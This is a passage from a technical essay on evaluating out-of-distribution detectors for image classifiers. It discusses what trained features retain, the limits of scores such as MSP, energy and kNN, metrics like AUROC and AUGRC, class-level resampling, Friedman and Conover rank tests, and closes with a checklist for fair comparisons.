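This rule is much like kNN with k = 1. In the one-feature example, cats and dogs could have a clear gap in v but none in h, so the guarantee could hold for the images but not for the classifier's features.

These results are about worst cases. A method that fails for some permitted pair may still work well on real photographs. None of the theorems ranks energy or kNN against MSP.

### What trained networks keep

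Detection on clean sets of new classes is well above chance, at about 80% AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Real networks must therefore keep some features that distinguish new classes from known ones, which is an objection to the wrong-questions argument.

To estimate how much they keep, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives a network's features and learns from examples to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The table compares its AUROC on a ResNet-50 with that of ten post-hoc detectors:

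| Test set | Classes | MSP | Best detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | New | 72.1 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | New | 80.2 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Familiar | 58.7 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Familiar | 80.7 | 88.5 | 96.4 |

Long and colleagues take the 20-point gap on SSB-hard as a sign that better detectors are possible, but the probe trains on half of the test set it is meant to detect, so it can learn that set's classes and style. It scores 96.4% on ImageNet-R, which has no new classes, so style can contribute a lot. On SSB-hard, contamination would limit a perfect detector of new classes to about 79%, so the probe's 96.8% must come partly from something other than recognising new classes.

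Li and colleagues use a similar probe to argue for a limit. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the probe's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, a gap they call "irreducible". That is too strong, because a linear probe draws only flat boundaries, and a curved boundary might separate more of the images. The probe shows that the features contain usable information, but it doesn't set a firm upper limit on any other score.

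### What a different score can gain

The final layer and the softmax can each lose information, so the best possible score based on features is at least as good as the best one based on logits, which is at least as good as the best one based on probabilities. Energy and kNN therefore have access to more information than MSP, but their formulas may not use it well.

The ideal score ranks images by the ratio p(h | familiar) / p(h | new), whose denominator depends on the new classes. Suppose familiar images have one feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a new class has mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking images by how close x is to 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them by −x gives 92.1%. If the new class has mean −2 instead, the first AUROC stays at 85.5% and the second falls to 7.9%. Without examples of the new class, nobody can know which direction to favour.

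Li and colleagues found the same problem in real features. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that best revealed a given OOD set raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for a vision transformer, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on plants. They also added MSP to the Mahalanobis score, which helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

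Researchers who propose new scores can avoid this limit only by assuming something about the new classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports its LogitGap score with a theorem for two known classes, which assumes that the features of unfamiliar inputs are noisy blends of the features of both. That assumption might hold for a new animal halfway between a cat and a dog, but not for the dogs whose features coincided with those of cats.

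The theory therefore predicts that replacing MSP will improve detection of some new classes, make no difference for those that share their features with a known class, and worsen detection of others. A replacement could still help with most new classes, and the consistent near-OOD gains that Shin and Kim report for PLUS may be an example. SCALE's results are more uneven. In Long and colleagues' tests, it beat MSP by about 5 points on both SSB-hard and NINCO, close to the lead its proposers reported, but by only 0.3 points on new dog breeds. On new objects in DomainNet, it trailed MSP by 2.0 to 2.4 points across three splits, and MSP had the highest AUROC of the ten post-hoc detectors in all three.

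## What a fair comparison requires

SCALE leads MSP by about 5 points on NINCO and trails it by about 2 on new objects in DomainNet, so a researcher can get either result by choosing the test. To prevent this, researchers should make and write down the main choices before computing any scores.

### Declaring the goal

In a fair comparison, the experimenter first decides which images the detector should flag. Jaeger and colleagues point out that tests of OOD detection and misclassification detection both use AUROC and differ only in how each image is labelled. Fixing the labels in advance stops a researcher from choosing whichever test favours the new detector.

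A comparison of new-class detectors needs a rule for images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier) leaves these images out, so a detector gets no credit for flagging an ordinary mistake. But someone who only wants to find new classes cares whether those images raise false alarms. It is safer to report two AUROCs, one comparing new-class images with correctly classified images and one comparing them with misclassified images. Readers can then combine the two for a classifier of any accuracy.

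### Choosing the test images

The cleanest OOD images come from classes held out of the collection that supplied the training images. Zhang and colleagues agree that this keeps covariate shift small, but they object that it leaves fewer in-distribution and OOD classes and makes the test less realistic. As a compromise, they include at least one set from the same source as the training data in every near-OOD group. For ImageNet that set is SSB-hard, which contains many objects from the training classes, so even a same-source set needs checking by eye.

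Long and colleagues warn that filtering images by eye takes a lot of work and can introduce the checker's biases. Having two people check independently reduces the risk of bias, provided neither can see the detectors' scores. If they can, they may look harder for faults in the images that the new detector got wrong. Publishing the list of removed images lets others dispute the removals.

The experimenter should then report each test set separately, since an average can conceal a set on which the new detector loses.

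### Tuning every method equally

Detectors should be tuned and tested on different images, because settings chosen on the test images give overoptimistic results. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues tune on 5,000 of the 50,000 familiar validation images and test on the other 45,000. They also use different classes for the OOD validation images and the OOD test images.

Results for outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on OOD images as well as familiar ones, suggest that validation images may need to differ from the test sets in more than their classes. Zhang and colleagues used training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD, compared with 80.3% for MSP. On far-OOD its AUROC was only 81.4%, below the 82.4% of kNN, which uses no training outliers. Zhang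 and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. A detector with one setting learns far less from its OOD images than outlier exposure does, but it is still safest to take validation images from a different collection as well as different classes.

An equal tuning budget means the same validation images, criterion and number of attempts for every method. Plain MSP has nothing to tune, so the baseline should also include MSP with a temperature. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier apply temperature scaling to all their logit-based scores. If experimenters tune the other detectors to maximise AUROC on OOD validation images, they should tune the temperature the same way, because the best temperature for calibration isn't necessarily the best for detection.

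### Varying the classifier

Krumpl and colleagues call for tests on many classifiers, since a detector may do well on a single one just because it happens to suit it. In their study, ASH, SCALE and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop detectors. By contrast, GRAM and fDBD averaged only about 2% below their results on that network across 56 training recipes.

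Retraining with a new random seed also changes the results, more for some detectors than others. In OpenOOD's three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the near-OOD AUROC was 0.25 points for MSP, 1.85 for ODIN and 2.40 for Mahalanobis. A single run of Mahalanobis could easily land 2 points from its average, a difference as large as many published gains.

A reasonable minimum might be four architectures, two of them transformers, each trained with a plain and a heavily regularised recipe and three seeds per recipe. That makes 24 classifiers, which takes a lot of compute on ImageNet but is manageable on smaller datasets. Using public checkpoints reduces the training needed, though they rarely come with several seeds.

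### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a deployed detector uses one. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the field for giving the threshold so little thought. Suppose a detector scores every familiar image at 0.501 and every new one at 0.500. Its AUROC is 100%, but there is almost no room for error in setting the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve, which penalises such poor separation. However, any measure of separation depends on how the scores are scaled, and MSP and kNN use very different scales.

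*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts it as an advantage that AUROC doesn't depend on how rare new classes are, but this makes AUROC a poor guide to how many alarms will be correct. That share is

correct alarms = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of inputs that are new, r is the share of new images the detector flags, and f is the share of familiar images it flags.

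Suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs show new classes, so 1,000 are new and 99,000 are familiar. Suppose also that the detector has an AUROC of 80%, about what MSP gets on ImageNet-OOD, and that its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The engineer can choose among these thresholds:

| Familiar images accepted | New images flagged | Familiar images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
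| 95% | 325 | 4,950 | 1 in 16 |
| 99% | 128 | 990 | 1 in 9 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 99 | 1 in 4 |

At the usual 95% threshold, only about one in six alarms would be correct, even with a perfect ranking, because the detector would flag 4,950 familiar images along with all 1,000 new ones. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but misses most of the new images.

By the same arithmetic, a typical gain in AUROC, from 80% to 82%, increases the number of new images flagged at the 95% threshold from 325 to 363, with the same 4,950 false alarms. The 38 extra finds could be useful to a museum with time to inspect 5,000 photographs, but neither detector is usable in a factory that stops its production line at every alarm.

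An engineer seldom knows π in advance, as Krumpl and colleagues acknowledge when they describe real inputs as a mixture with an unknown share of OOD images. If a paper reports r and f at several thresholds, readers can insert a plausible π themselves.

### AURC and AUGRC

If the goal is to catch failures, the accuracy of the classifier matters as well as the ranking of the images. Researchers therefore often use measures based on coverage, which is the share of inputs the detector accepts. The selective risk at threshold τ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

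selective risk(τ) = P(wrong | s(x) ≥ τ)

Any answer to a new-class image counts as wrong. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They replace the selective risk with the generalised risk, the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted:

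generalised risk(τ) = P(wrong and s(x) ≥ τ)

AUGRC is the average of this quantity over all levels of coverage. A small example shows the difference. A classifier answers ten images and gets one wrong. The table gives the two averages over the ten possible cut-offs, depending on where the wrong answer falls in the order of confidence:

| Position of the mistake | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.100 |
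| 2 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the mistake from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.100, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers AURC by only 0.011. Moving it down one place always lowers AUGRC by 0.010.

Traub and colleagues found this problem in a real comparison on CIFAR-10. AURC favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking because four of the other method's 446 failures were very confident. The images behind such failures had ambiguous or wrong labels. Contaminated OOD sets could cause the same problem, since a confident prediction on a familiar object labelled as new would be counted as a failure. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the datasets.

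With a right-or-wrong measure of error, AUGRC has a simple link to AUROC. If a is the share of answers that are right, and AUROC_f is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The last term is the value for a perfect ranking. If a classifier that is 76% accurate on familiar classes is tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K and the 31,807 images of ImageNet-OOD, about 46% of its answers are right, so even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of 14.3%. With the average failure-detection AUROCs that Yang and colleagues reported (86.9% for MSP and 84.1% for the maximum logit), the formula gives about 17.6% and 18.3%. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the maximum logit therefore lets through 0.7 more wrong answers per 100 inputs than MSP.

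When post-hoc detectors share one classifier and one set of test images, a is the same for all of them, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC_f does. AUGRC becomes useful when methods change the classifier. It also depends on how many new-class images are in the test, so values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same mixture of images.

### Uncertainty in a difference

An experimenter comparing two detectors should run both on the same images and study the difference between their results. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 1 point and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because some images are hard for both detectors. The standard error of the difference is then √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or about 0.45 points. Treating the results as independent would give 1.41 points and could hide a real gain.

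The opposite mistake is to treat every OOD image as independent. If a detector accepts one photograph of a particular mushroom, it will probably accept others. With m images per class and a correlation of ρ between images of the same class, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, or about 92 per class. A within-class correlation of 0.1 (an assumption, since it varies between detectors) would make the variance about 10 times what it would be if the images were independent. The 5,879 images would then carry about as much information as 580 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

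Resampling whole classes accounts for this:

1. Draw 64 classes at random from NINCO's 64, allowing repeats, and take all of their images.
2. Draw familiar images at random within each known class. (The known classes stay the same, because the classifier has no others.)
3. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this sample and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

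Experimenters should resample the unit they hope to generalise to. For surgical videos that unit is the operation, since resampling frames from one operation cannot show how much operations vary. Resampling images also doesn't capture the effect of retraining, so experimenters should calculate the difference between methods for each training seed and report the spread.

Traub and colleagues resampled the test set 500 times, drawing individual images, and then ran significance tests with the 500 resamples as the data. The resamples help show whether a ranking is stable, but the tests treat them as separate experiments. Drawing 5,000 would make even smaller differences "significant" without adding new images. The range in step 4 doesn't have this flaw, because more resamples only make its ends more precise.

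### Rank tests for many detectors

Comparing 20 detectors on dozens of classifiers calls for a different kind of test. The Friedman test ranks the k detectors within each of n blocks, where a block might be one classifier with one OOD set. It then checks whether the average ranks R̄_j differ more than chance would allow:

χ² = [12n / (k(k + 1))] · Σ_j (R̄_j − (k + 1)/2)²

Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 classifiers and obtained a χ² of 468. If all the detectors were equally good, it would be around 20, one less than the number of detectors. The detectors clearly differ, but the test doesn't show which ones. Even the order of SCALE and GRAM, the two with the best mean ranks, is uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.08 to 6.22 and 5.84 to 7.24).

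Conover's test compares the detectors in pairs after a Friedman test has found a difference. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use it to form groups in which no detector differs significantly from any other. If A is indistinguishable from B, and B from C, but A is significantly better than C, the groups are {A, B} and {B, C}. It is then accurate to report that A and B share first place.

Comparing every pair of 22 detectors takes 231 tests. If all the detectors were equally good, a 5% significance level would still produce about 12 false differences. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct for this in their main analysis. When they checked the results with Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, every leading group kept all its original members. Some detectors they had excluded might also belong in the leading groups.

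The blocks also need to be reasonably independent. Testing one classifier on five OOD sets provides less evidence than testing five classifiers. Several of Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks differ only in the strength of the same adversarial training. The result can also depend on the measure. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier switched from AUGRC to FPR95, the previous winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 settings, but that group grew from an average of 2.5 detectors to 4.1.

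Ranks do not record the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.01 points on every classifier counts the same as a lead of 10. A significant difference is therefore evidence only that a gain exists. With enough classifiers, a gain of 0.3 AUROC points could be significant on any of these tests, but in the example with 100,000 inputs it would mean finding only about six more of the 1,000 new images. The experimenter should state in advance how large a gain would justify the extra memory, time and tuning, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above that figure.

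### The dispute over OOD validation images

Researchers disagree over whether a detector's settings may depend on OOD images at all. Some object that real new classes are unknown before deployment. Krumpl and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer post-hoc detectors, which they say require no exposure to OOD data, yet they tune theirs on a validation set that includes some. But an engineer can nearly always find pictures from outside the known classes, and Lee and Kang found that tuning a single constant on such pictures didn't inflate the detector's score.

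Tuning on familiar images alone can also skew the comparison. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier choose the settings with the lowest AUGRC on ID validation images, meaning those that best detect the classifier's mistakes. These settings may not suit new-class detection.

Both kinds of result are legitimate if the paper labels them clearly. An engineer who has plenty of unfamiliar pictures can go by results like FOLD's, and one who doesn't can go by results like AutoFOLD's, which were almost 2 points lower.

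### The dispute over changes of style

Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for full-spectrum detection, which treats known classes in unfamiliar styles as ID. First, a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something new. Second, a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when an input is flagged as OOD, so wrongly flagging a known class in an unusual style loses an answer the classifier might have got right.

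In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest fall in near-OOD AUROC. Its score fell from 72.85% to 66.17%, while MSP's fell 15 points to 60.79%. SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, had the highest score, 69.66%, when used with a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix.

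These averages mix 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 50,000 shifted or newly collected images. On the shifted or new images alone, MSP has an AUROC of about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, and MOS has about 60%.

The case against full-spectrum detection is that accepting these shifted images can be dangerous. By the same arithmetic, the standard ResNet-50 is about 35% accurate on them, so a detector that accepted them all would let through nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Zhang and colleagues' labels are still correct for new-class detection, because a misclassified cartoon of a dog doesn't show a new class. The experimenter can satisfy both sides by reporting results on the shifted images separately, split by whether the classifier got them right.

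### The dispute over a single average

The ranking of detectors depends on the mixture of test sets, although an engineer who has to install one detector without knowing what will turn up has a fair reason to want a single ranking. MSP leads kNN by 1.0 points on average across the near-OOD groups of OpenOOD's four benchmarks. Adding the four far-OOD groups with equal weight puts kNN ahead by 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins across their benchmarks.

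Even dividing OOD sets into near and far can be too coarse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight detectors tied for first on the far-OOD sets for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. After they split those sets into mid and far, one detector led on the mid sets and two others led on the far sets. Long and colleagues go further and report results for each level of content and style shift.

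A paper should report the separate results first. If it also needs a single figure, the experimenter should fix the weights before the test and base them on the inputs the detector is likely to receive. For new-class detection, house numbers and textures should get little or no weight.

### Checklist

- State whether misclassified familiar images and changes of style should raise an alarm.
- Use new classes from the same source as the training data, and have people check the images without seeing any scores.
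- Give every method the same validation images and number of attempts, and include temperature-scaled MSP.
- Label results by whether the tuning used OOD images.
- Test convolutional networks and transformers, with several training recipes and seeds.
- Report AUROC for each test set, plus the share of new and familiar images flagged at several thresholds.
- Use AUGRC if the goal is to catch failures and the methods change the classifier.
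- Give a confidence interval for the paired difference from MSP, resampling whole classes.
- Decide before the test how large a gain would be worth having.
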